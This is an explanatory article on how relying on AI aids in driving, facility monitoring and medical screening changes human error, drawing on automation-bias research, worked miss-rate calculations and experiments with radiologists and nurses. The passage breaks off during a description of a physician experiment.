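# Reliance on AI assistance in driving, facility monitoring and medicine: how it changes human error and what it demands of the systems

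## Three kinds of work and the terms needed to describe relying on AI

Artificial intelligence now assists people in tasks where a mistake can injure or kill. It steers cars along motorways, raises alarms in control rooms and security offices, and marks suspected disease on medical scans. In the settings covered here, a person remains responsible for the result. The driver must watch the road, the operator judge the alarm and the doctor sign the report. An AI aid is a system that advises or alerts the person responsible, or performs part of their task.

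People who work with an aid that is usually right check less themselves. They tend to make fewer errors in total but also to miss what the aid misses. Psychologists and engineers were describing this problem by the early 1980s, in process plants and aircraft whose automation would not count as AI today. As reliance grows, safety depends more on the aid and on everything that supports it, from sensors to software updates (the software stack). How much an error matters depends partly on how long the person has to correct it.

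### Seconds, minutes and days

When a commuter on a motorway switches on the car's steering and speed control, the car keeps to its lane and holds its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must still look out for a stopped car, debris or a closed lane, and must brake or steer if the car does not. Engineers call this partial driving automation, or Level 2. The number comes from SAE International's engineering standard *J3016*, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table lists the standard's six levels and gives their availability from the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

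| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Widespread, often with warnings and emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Many cars |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Private cars since the mid-2010s |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Driver, when alerted | Select cars since 2021 |
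| 4, high | System | System | System, within set conditions | Taxi and ride-hailing services in certain cities |
| 5, full | System | System | System, everywhere | None |

For the driver, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 system monitors the road and alerts the driver when it needs them to take over. A Level 2 system does not guarantee either. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that a Level 2 driver is responsible for detecting failures of the automation as well as hazards on the road. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who neglects the road "still has the role of driver", and so keeps these responsibilities.

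A driver who has looked away has little time to react. One of the Fords in the NTSB's report was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a stationary car. At that speed a vehicle covers about 33 metres a second, so a driver who looks up three seconds before impact has about 100 metres to understand the scene and act.

Ford said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, and puts total use at more than 500 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). The vehicle count covers only one manufacturer and doesn't show how often owners turn the system on. Demand seems to be growing. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, which covers 2019 to 2025, found that preferences moved toward Level 2 regardless of the level people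 had first chosen, though malfunction was the concern they reported most often.

In a chemical plant's control room, software reads the sensors and raises an alarm when a value looks wrong. The operator must decide whether the alarm is real, trace the cause and, if necessary, run the process by hand. A security guard watching camera feeds has a similar job. When software picks out a person near a fence, the guard looks at the clip and decides whether to send someone.

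Operators and guards often have minutes to respond, but not always. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that manual shutdown works where the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Some failures take only seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. Level 2 driving relies on a person to handle failures that develop about that fast, with automatic emergency braking as a partial backup.

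A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has more time. The software outlines suspicious areas or gives the image a score, but the radiologist must still examine the whole image, including the unmarked parts, and decide whether to call the patient back. Days usually pass before treatment starts, and in that time a colleague or a further test may reveal a mistake. These checks protect patients better against false alarms than against missed tumours, because a patient with a clear result may have no further test until the next screening round. Some hospital work allows less time, and a nurse answering a bedside alarm is in much the same position as the plant operator.

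Figures for the use of AI in control rooms and hospitals are harder to establish than Ford's. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes adoption data for particular occupations as scarce, especially outside the United States. It reports that 46% of all US workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024. That figure covers chatbots and similar tools in every kind of job, so it is at best a rough guide to how many operators or radiologists work with a specialised aid.

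### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

Bainbridge's paper explains why the work left to the person is harder than it looks. When designers see operators as unreliable, they automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, plus the job of watching the automation.

Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log helps little, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

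Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without use (one form of deskilling) and because an operator who has not been running the process lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An emergency allows no such preparation, and it requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

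Automatic control can make matters worse by compensating for a fault until it can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge's rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A silent failure, by contrast, gives the user no sign that the aid has stopped working properly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground.

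*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, supported by scattered studies of plants and pilots. It gives good reasons to expect trouble but doesn't measure how much there is.

### Relying too much and too little

Reliance means letting an aid's output, or the absence of an alert, replace some of one's own checking. Aids are meant to be relied on to some extent. How much reliance is sensible depends first on the aid's accuracy, measured by its sensitivity (the share of real problems it detects) and its specificity (the share of harmless cases it correctly passes).

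Suppose the guard's software screens 10,000 clips, of which 10 show an intruder, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 9 of the intruder clips and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in ten is real. Of the nearly 9,900 clips it doesn't flag, only one shows an intruder. The guard therefore has good reason to doubt the alerts and little reason to open the unflagged clips, even though one of them shows the intruder the software missed.

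Over-reliance means relying on the aid more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. An aid that is excellent on average can still perform poorly in particular conditions. Both crashes in the NTSB's report involved a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness, a combination that was probably beyond the Fords' collision-avoidance systems. The investigators listed over-reliance on the automation among the drivers' failings, alongside distraction in one crash and impairment, speeding and likely phone use in the other. Trusting the same car to hold its lane in daylight traffic might have been reasonable.

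Under-reliance is also an error. A guard who has opened a hundred false alerts may ignore a real one, a driver may switch off emergency braking after it has triggered for no reason, and a radiologist may dismiss a mark that correctly locates a cancer. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse", terms that researchers still use. They said that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored how rare the condition was. They also used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard to its effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product, like the arbitrary collection of leftover tasks Bainbridge described.

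Disuse can waste a good system. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) summarised earlier research as showing that operators often both under-use some aids and rely too heavily on others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that across many experiments, people with AI beat people alone on average, but often do worse than whichever of the person or the AI is better alone. Under-use and over-reliance together may help to explain this pattern, because someone who always knew when to defer to the aid would avoid doing worse.

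### Omission errors, commission errors and the error profile

Relying on an AI aid can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a driver fails to brake for a stopped lorry because the car did not brake, an operator overlooks a rising pressure because no alarm sounded, or a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software did not mark. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when an operator shuts down a working pump because of a false alarm, a driver accepts a suggested lane change into an occupied lane, or a doctor sends a healthy patient for a biopsy because the software marked a shadow. Many of these errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

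Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of its kind for cockpit tasks. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the method, and the report's figures match those of the 1999 experiment.

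Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt on 88, no prompt on 6 and a wrong prompt on 6. Skitka reports each group's average score, and subtracting that score from the number of events gives the average number of errors per person.

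| What the aid did | Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Prompted wrongly | 6 | 3.92 | About 0 |
| All events | 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The students with the aid made about 30% fewer errors. But they missed 41% of the events on which it gave no prompt, compared with 3% for the students working alone, and they followed its wrong advice 65% of the time. More than half of their errors fell on the 12 events where the aid failed. The term "error profile" refers to this distribution, meaning which errors people make, on which cases and how often, as distinct from the total. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it. That is true for the events where the aid failed, but the students with the aid made fewer errors overall.

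For the six events without a prompt, Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing, so comparing the two groups is more reliable than comparing the table's rows. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and their aid failed twelve times in just over an hour. Equipment in real use usually fails much less often, and if Bainbridge was right about vigilance, rarer failures should be harder to catch.

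Professional pilots made commission errors as well. In simulated flights described by Aviation Today, the crew-alerting display showed a false engine-fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other fire indicators. The same pilots wrote afterwards on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

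Skitka's student participants failed to check the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. This does not fit the explanation that people think too highly of machines. The students also showed no sign of using the saved effort elsewhere, since their tracking was no better than the other group's and they found the session just as difficult. Skitka's explanations included mental shortcuts and the habit of working less hard when someone or something shares the task.

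Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe the causes of omission errors and so lead to the wrong remedy. Organisations that see over-reliance tend to turn to training or new procedures, which address only some of the mechanisms behind these errors. The objection is a good one, and the term is safest when used to describe behaviour without implying a cause.

Most of this early work concerned automation without AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias still occurs with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. They cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

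## How an aid that is usually right changes which errors are made

Skitka's students made fewer errors with an aid but missed many more of the events it did not announce. Whether an aid is worth using depends on how often it misses a problem and how well people check when it gives no alert. In breast screening, researchers have measured some of the numbers needed to judge this.

### Combining the AI's misses with the radiologist's

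Consider only women who have cancer. The AI either marks the cancer on the scan or stays silent, and in both situations the radiologist may still miss it. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of cancers that the radiologist misses when working with the AI, is therefore a sum:

joint miss rate = (AI miss rate × human miss rate when the AI is silent) + (AI detection rate × human miss rate when it flags)

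The AI counts as silent here whenever it fails to mark the cancer, even if it marks something harmless elsewhere on the scan. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) derives this formula for the same task. The formula needs no assumption about how the AI affects the radiologist, because the two human miss rates already include any influence. It also works for false alarms if we count healthy women recalled for tests instead of missed cancers.

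Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers. A radiologist working alone misses 29% of the cancers the AI would miss and 20% of the rest, or 20.9% in all. When relying on the AI, the same radiologist misses 61% of the cancers it doesn't flag and 5% of those it does. The 29% and 61% come from an experiment with breast-screening readers in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), and the other figures are assumptions. The results for 1,000 women with cancer are as follows.

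| | Cancers | Missed without the AI | Missed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI silent | 100 | 29 | 61 |
| AI flags the cancer | 900 | 180 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 209 | 106 |
| Share of misses on cancers the AI misses | | 14% | 58% |

With the AI, the share of cancers that the radiologist misses falls from 20.9% to 10.6%. The radiologist finds 135 more of the cancers that the AI flags but 32 fewer of those it doesn't. As a result, the proportion of missed cancers that the AI also fails to flag rises from one in seven to more than half.

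Multiplying the miss rates of the AI and the radiologist, as if they were two separate checks, gives 10% × 20.9%, or about 2.1%, which is a fifth of the true figure. Part of the gap arises because some cancers are hard for everyone. The radiologist working alone misses 29% of the cancers that the AI misses, compared with 20.9% on average, and this alone raises the product to 2.9%. Strigini and colleagues account for such overlap by adding a covariance term to the product. The term is positive when the same cases are hard for both, and here it is 0.8 percentage points.

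Reliance on the AI adds further misses. The miss rate of a radiologist working alone doesn't include this effect, because the radiologist knows that no software is searching the scan. With the AI, the radiologist misses 61% of the cancers it leaves unmarked, which raises the 2.9% to 6.1%. The remaining 4.5 points are cancers that the AI flags and the radiologist dismisses. Multiplying the miss rates leaves these out because it assumes that a correct flag always leads to a correct decision.

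Real readers and software do tend to fail on the same cases. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without an older detection tool. The trial had found no significant effect on average. The tool mostly marked cancers that readers were likely to recall anyway and failed to mark most of those they would miss. The reanalysis also suggested that the tool made easy cancers easier to detect and difficult ones harder, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. The analysis was exploratory, and the balance could differ with another mix of readers and cases.

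### Where the aid starts to do harm

The formula also gives the point at which a poor aid becomes worse than none. The reliant radiologist misses 5% of the cancers the AI flags and 61% of those it misses, so the joint miss rate is 5% plus 0.56 times the AI's miss rate. If the radiologist's unaided miss rate stays at 20.9%, the aided and unaided rates are equal when the AI misses about 28% of cancers. With an AI worse than that, the radiologist misses more cancers than without it, even though the AI may still flag seven in ten.

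The break-even point depends heavily on what the radiologist does when the AI is silent.

| Human miss rate when the AI is silent | AI miss rate at which the aid starts to harm |
|---|---|
| 29% | About 66% |
| 61% | About 28% |
| 100% | About 17% |

A radiologist who misses 29% is as careful as one working without the AI, and can use a very poor aid without doing worse. When the AI misses 66% of cancers, the radiologist would nearly always have found the ones it flags anyway, so the flags add nothing. The bottom row describes a radiologist who never looks beyond the flags. Even that radiologist does better with the aid than without it if the aid misses fewer than about one cancer in six.

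These figures assume that the human miss rates stay fixed while the AI gets better or worse. People do adapt, but they need evidence that the AI has changed. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are rare in screening and the software misses few of them, so a reader may not see enough misses to notice a change in the miss rate. An AI could deteriorate past the break-even point before its users became more careful.

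Even if the AI flagged every cancer, this radiologist would still dismiss 5% of them unless the radiologist's own judgement improved.

How much an improvement to cancer-detection software helps its users depends on which misses it removes. Strigini and colleagues worked through an example with invented but realistic numbers, in which 90% of cancers were easy to detect and 10% were difficult. The software missed 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones, and readers using it missed 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowered the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%, although it removed fewer software misses, about 37 per 1,000 cancers compared with 57.

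Readers needed little help with the easy cancers, missing 18% when the software did not flag them and 14% when it did. For difficult cancers, the miss rates were 90% and 40%. Lowering the software's average miss rate may therefore help little if the gains come on cases that people handle well by themselves. Software that is mediocre on average but good at finding what people overlook could help more.

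It can be difficult to tell which cases those are. Strigini and colleagues note that a large gap between the two human miss rates may mean that the flags help, or only that the software and the reader both succeed on the simpler cases in a group and fail on the harder ones. Comparing the same cases with and without the aid, as Taib and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

### Why most alarms about rare problems are false

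The calculation so far has left out women without cancer, who make up more than 99% of those screened, according to Strigini and colleagues. Intruders, gas leaks and stopped lorries are also rare compared with the hours that guards, operators and drivers spend watching for them. The rarer the event, the larger the share of alerts that are false, for an aid of the same accuracy.

Take an aid with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and change only how common the problem is.

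| Cases with the problem | Alerts that are real | Silences that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 82 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 12 | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 112 | About 1 in 9,000 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the security guard's 10,000 clips. The aid is as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one, but harmless cases outnumber real ones so heavily there that a 10% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

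Better sensitivity would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. If the aid caught every problem, one alert in 101 would be real instead of one in 112. For half of the alerts to be real, the aid would have to flag no more than about one harmless case in 1,100. Designers usually have to trade missed problems against false alerts, because a setting that catches more of the real problems also flags more harmless cases. The detection tool that Alberdi and colleagues studied was heavily weighted towards catching cancers. It reportedly found up to 90% of them, and in one study it placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. In a population where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, nearly all such marks are false.

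### Obeying alerts and trusting silence

False alarms and misses affect different parts of a person's behaviour. In an experiment by Joachim Meyer, students classified items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. Meyer (2001) then suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, which he called compliance and reliance. His later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, developed the distinction into a general account of how people respond to warnings.

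Compliance means acting as though there is a problem when the aid gives an alert. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower use of the word, means taking no precautions while the aid is silent. A sensible person would base compliance on how often alerts are real and reliance on how often silence means there is no problem, so false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

In the joint-miss formula, compliance determines the human miss rate when the AI flags a cancer, and reliance determines it when the AI does not. The miss rate for flagged cancers was 5% in the example. If false marks made the radiologist so sceptical that it rose to about 16%, the joint miss rate would return to 20.9% and the AI would provide no benefit. An aid can therefore lose its value because people ignore its correct alerts, even if they check unflagged cases as carefully as before.

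The rarer the problem an aid looks for, the less likely its alerts are to be right and the more likely its silences are. In the table's 1-in-100 row, 10,000 cases produce 990 false alarms and 10 misses. The person using the aid sees false alarms constantly but has few misses to notice, and in screening many of those go unnoticed until a later round. People therefore learn to doubt the alerts and trust the silences, as the guard had good reason to do.

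People don't follow this logic perfectly. Meyer's students only partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment. They found the uninformative warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they needed for the task.

Compliance and reliance are also not fully separate. Later laboratory work found that false alarms can reduce reliance too, apparently because people who notice an aid's obvious errors also begin to doubt it when it gives no alarm. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that false alarms may instead increase reliance in mammography, because when most marks are false, an unmarked scan is more informative than a marked one and readers may give it less attention. This is an interpretation of readers' behaviour, and the laboratory tasks were simpler than reading a scan and gave quicker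 feedback. Designers cannot safely assume that extra false alarms will at least keep people alert.

### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

Suppose an operator reviews 100 cases a day, one case in 1,000 has a real problem, and the aid misses 10% of the real problems. The operator will meet one missed problem about every 100 working days. If the aid misses only 1%, the interval grows to about 1,000 working days, or more than four years. An operator could work for years without seeing the failure they are there to catch, and would have little chance to learn what it looks like.

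Each check also takes time from other work and almost never finds anything. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives attention the central role in explaining complacency and automation bias. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated task, appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. If attention is limited, people will tend to move it away from whatever has given them the least trouble, which is usually the most reliable aid.

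People's errors depend on how much of the work the automation does as well as on how reliable it is. Across 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation, people with more automation generally performed better while it worked and worse when it stopped and they had to take over. The pattern was stronger when the automation helped choose the action rather than only presenting information. Software that marks a suspicious area and a car that steers differ in a similar way.

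Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. Most of the data came from students. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, not how often it failed, so they support the argument about rare failures only indirectly.

Even so, a better aid can improve safety while its users get worse at catching its failures. Suppose the AI in the mammography example misses 5% of cancers instead of 10%. If the radiologist's behaviour stays the same, the joint miss rate falls from 10.6% to 7.8%. If the radiologist responds by no longer looking for unmarked cancers, and so catches none that the AI misses, the rate falls only to about 9.8%. That loses most of the improvement, but the rate is still lower than before.

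### One model at many sites

Radiologists working alone make different mistakes from one another. One tends to overlook faint calcium deposits, another is tired on Friday afternoons, and a cancer that one misses may be obvious to a colleague. Strigini and colleagues observe that every pattern-recognition algorithm, like every human reader, is more likely to fail on certain cases. When many hospitals install the same model, it tends to fail on the same kinds of cases in all of them, and the people who rely on it become more likely to get those cases wrong too.

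A second opinion shows the effect most clearly. Britain's screening programme was already using two readers when Strigini and colleagues wrote. Suppose that two radiologists read each scan separately and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. Suppose also that, once one knows whether the AI flags a cancer, one radiologist's error says nothing about the other's. Using the rates from the earlier example, the results are:

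| | One radiologist misses | Both radiologists miss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 20.9% | 4.4% |
| Both relying on the same AI | 10.6% | 3.9% |

The AI halves the number of cancers that one radiologist misses, but it reduces the number that both miss by only about a ninth. The AI itself missed 94% of the cancers that both radiologists still miss when using it. If the two radiologists each used a different AI, and there was no tendency to fail on the same cases, they would together miss only 1.1% of cancers. This is an ideal case, because some cancers are hard for any reader or model. The figures in the table are probably too low for the same reason. But the comparison shows that a second reader protects patients less when both readers depend on the same model.

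The same applies to a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital. If a cancer is of the kind the AI misses, two radiologists working without AI have about an 8% chance of both overlooking it. If both rely on the same AI, the chance is about 37%.

When hospitals share an AI model, a drop in its performance also affects all of them at once. Suppose 50 hospitals each see 200 women with cancer a year, 10,000 in total. If the radiologists at one hospital, working without AI, began to miss cancers twice as often, they would miss about 42 more a year. Now suppose all 50 hospitals use the same AI and its miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The radiologists and the AI together would then miss 21.8% of cancers, slightly more than radiologists miss without AI, and the 50 hospitals would miss about 1,120 more cancers a year than before the rise. Strigini and colleagues list maintenance, differences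 in X-ray film and retuning of the algorithm among the possible causes of such a change.

A single correction can remove a shared error everywhere, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of radiologists who each have their own blind spot. But somebody has to detect the error first, and comparing hospitals may not reveal it when all of them are missing the same cancers.

### Whether a lower total is enough

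A hospital manager might object that the pattern of errors matters little when the AI prevents 103 missed cancers in every 1,000, as in the original example. The women concerned gain nothing from a more natural spread of errors, and withholding the AI because the remaining mistakes follow a pattern would harm many patients to protect a few. This objection is strong, and it is often right for a single hospital whose AI and staff perform steadily.

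A lower total number of errors guarantees less harm only if the errors are about equally harmful. The AI in the example prevents 135 misses among the cancers it flags and adds 32 among those it doesn't. If a miss in the second group does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as one in the first, the AI makes things worse despite the lower total. Such a large difference may be unlikely in breast screening, though it might arise if the AI tended to miss fast-growing tumours. It is easier to imagine in driving, where an aid that prevented many low-speed bumps but left drivers less ready for a stopped vehicle on a motorway could reduce crashes but increase deaths.

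Errors caused by an aid's false alarms should be counted too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts did better overall with the AI, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Judging the AI only by overall accuracy would favour using it, perhaps rightly, but would hide the cases in which it turned a right answer into a wrong one. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) warn that common assessment methods may miss such effects.

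The total must also be measured on cases like those the aid will be used on. In the example from Strigini and colleagues with easy and difficult cancers, the same readers and software missed 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth were difficult, but 18.9% in practice, where only a tenth were. The trial therefore overstated the miss rate. A trial with too few difficult cases would understate it, and a hospital could then adopt an aid that harmed its patients. A hospital that knows the miss rate for each kind of case can recalculate the total for its own patients, which it cannot do from a single average.

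Finally, good combined results have to hold up over time. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, argue that such results can conceal growing dependence and a loss of unaided skill. They propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and treating a decline as a warning, even if performance with the AI is still improving. Their evidence is a computer simulation, so it cannot show how quickly real skills fade. The tests would still measure how many problems people would miss if they had to work without the aid, which the joint miss rate leaves out.

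## Experiments with doctors and nurses given wrong AI advice

The result of the mammography example depended heavily on how often a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI has left unmarked. The 61% used for this rate came from ten readers in the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Taib and colleagues had them examine 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial detection tool. The tool scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10.

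The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases and marked something harmless in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, including 26 cancers.

### Cancers the AI leaves unmarked

Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, a typical reader found ten without AI (median sensitivity 71%) but only five or six with it (39%).

Eye-tracking cameras showed that on these 14 cases the readers made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) a second without AI and 0.44 with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The direction of the change fits that explanation, but the difference is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which seems too little to explain the loss of four or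 five cancers in 14. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. A count of fixations cannot distinguish that error of judgement from an error of search.

When the AI falsely marked scans of healthy women, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although false marks would be expected to increase recalls. This is partly because the scans looked suspicious to people too, and a typical reader working alone would have recalled 11 of the 14 women. The AI's scores may also have reassured some readers, since someone already worried about an area may take a score of 35 out of 100 to mean that it is probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the tool placed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked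 an area for recall when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

Taib and colleagues also found slightly shorter fixations on the false-alarm cases, 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56, and interpreted this as a quicker and more superficial look at the marks. They advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. But the readers still recalled most of the healthy women in these cases, so their ability to dismiss false marks was limited. Extra marks also took time, with the median reading rising from 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks to 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

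All the readers worked without AI first, so sensitivity could have fallen and specificity risen because they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. Their gaze counts against this explanation, because it changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a general change in how they worked should have appeared on other cases too.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also tracked radiologists' eye movements but reached a more favourable result. Twelve screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without an AI tool. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. This figure is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy scan. Sensitivity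 rose from 82% to 87%, though that difference could be due to chance.

With the AI, these radiologists fixated on less of the breast (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1%) and spent an extra second looking at the tumour. Focusing on a smaller area helps when the AI marks the right place but is risky when it doesn't. Gommers and colleagues averaged their results over all 150 scans, while Taib and colleagues reported the AI's misses separately, so the same radiologists could produce both results.

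Experience may protect people better against false marks than against missing ones, because an expert can examine a mark and reject it but gets no prompt to look when the AI leaves a tumour unmarked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for bulges in the arteries. Of the scans where the AI wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers rated 63% as clear when working alone and 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times.

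Earlier evidence had suggested that wrong advice misleads experts too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment drew attention to the problem, but the AI was simulated.

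### Nurses and a misleading risk score

Hospital warning systems often give every patient a risk score. When the system misses a problem, the nurse sees a low score, which can be more reassuring than a scan on which the AI has marked nothing.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, ran an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. Every display included vital signs and laboratory results. One condition had no AI. In the others, the AI added a percentage predicting the need for emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

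Participants did well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low. They performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages compare the participants' ratings with and without AI, so they don't mean that nurses misjudged 96% of patients. The score can be pictured as the gap between nurses' average concern for emergencies and for stable patients. If nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher, a 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes the gap, and a 120% decline means the nurses are slightly more worried about the stable patients.

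Both ranges describe extremes, and most predictions in use would fall between them. At the midpoints of the two ranges, one very misleading prediction cancels the benefit of about 1.8 very accurate ones. The harm in a given hospital depends on how often its system is badly wrong.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves, so the two might have corrected each other's mistakes, but misleading predictions led participants to rate emergencies as non-emergencies, and the reverse. Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or to participants deliberately letting the AI judge. The annotations made little difference when the percentage was also shown. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) notes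 that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction.

Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show how well professionals would cope. But the students could see the evidence that contradicted the AI's advice, so a lack of information is less likely to explain the result.

### Doctors who see that the AI is wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice a faulty AI when they learn what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

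The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. The physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, though the correct answer was 50 for both groups.

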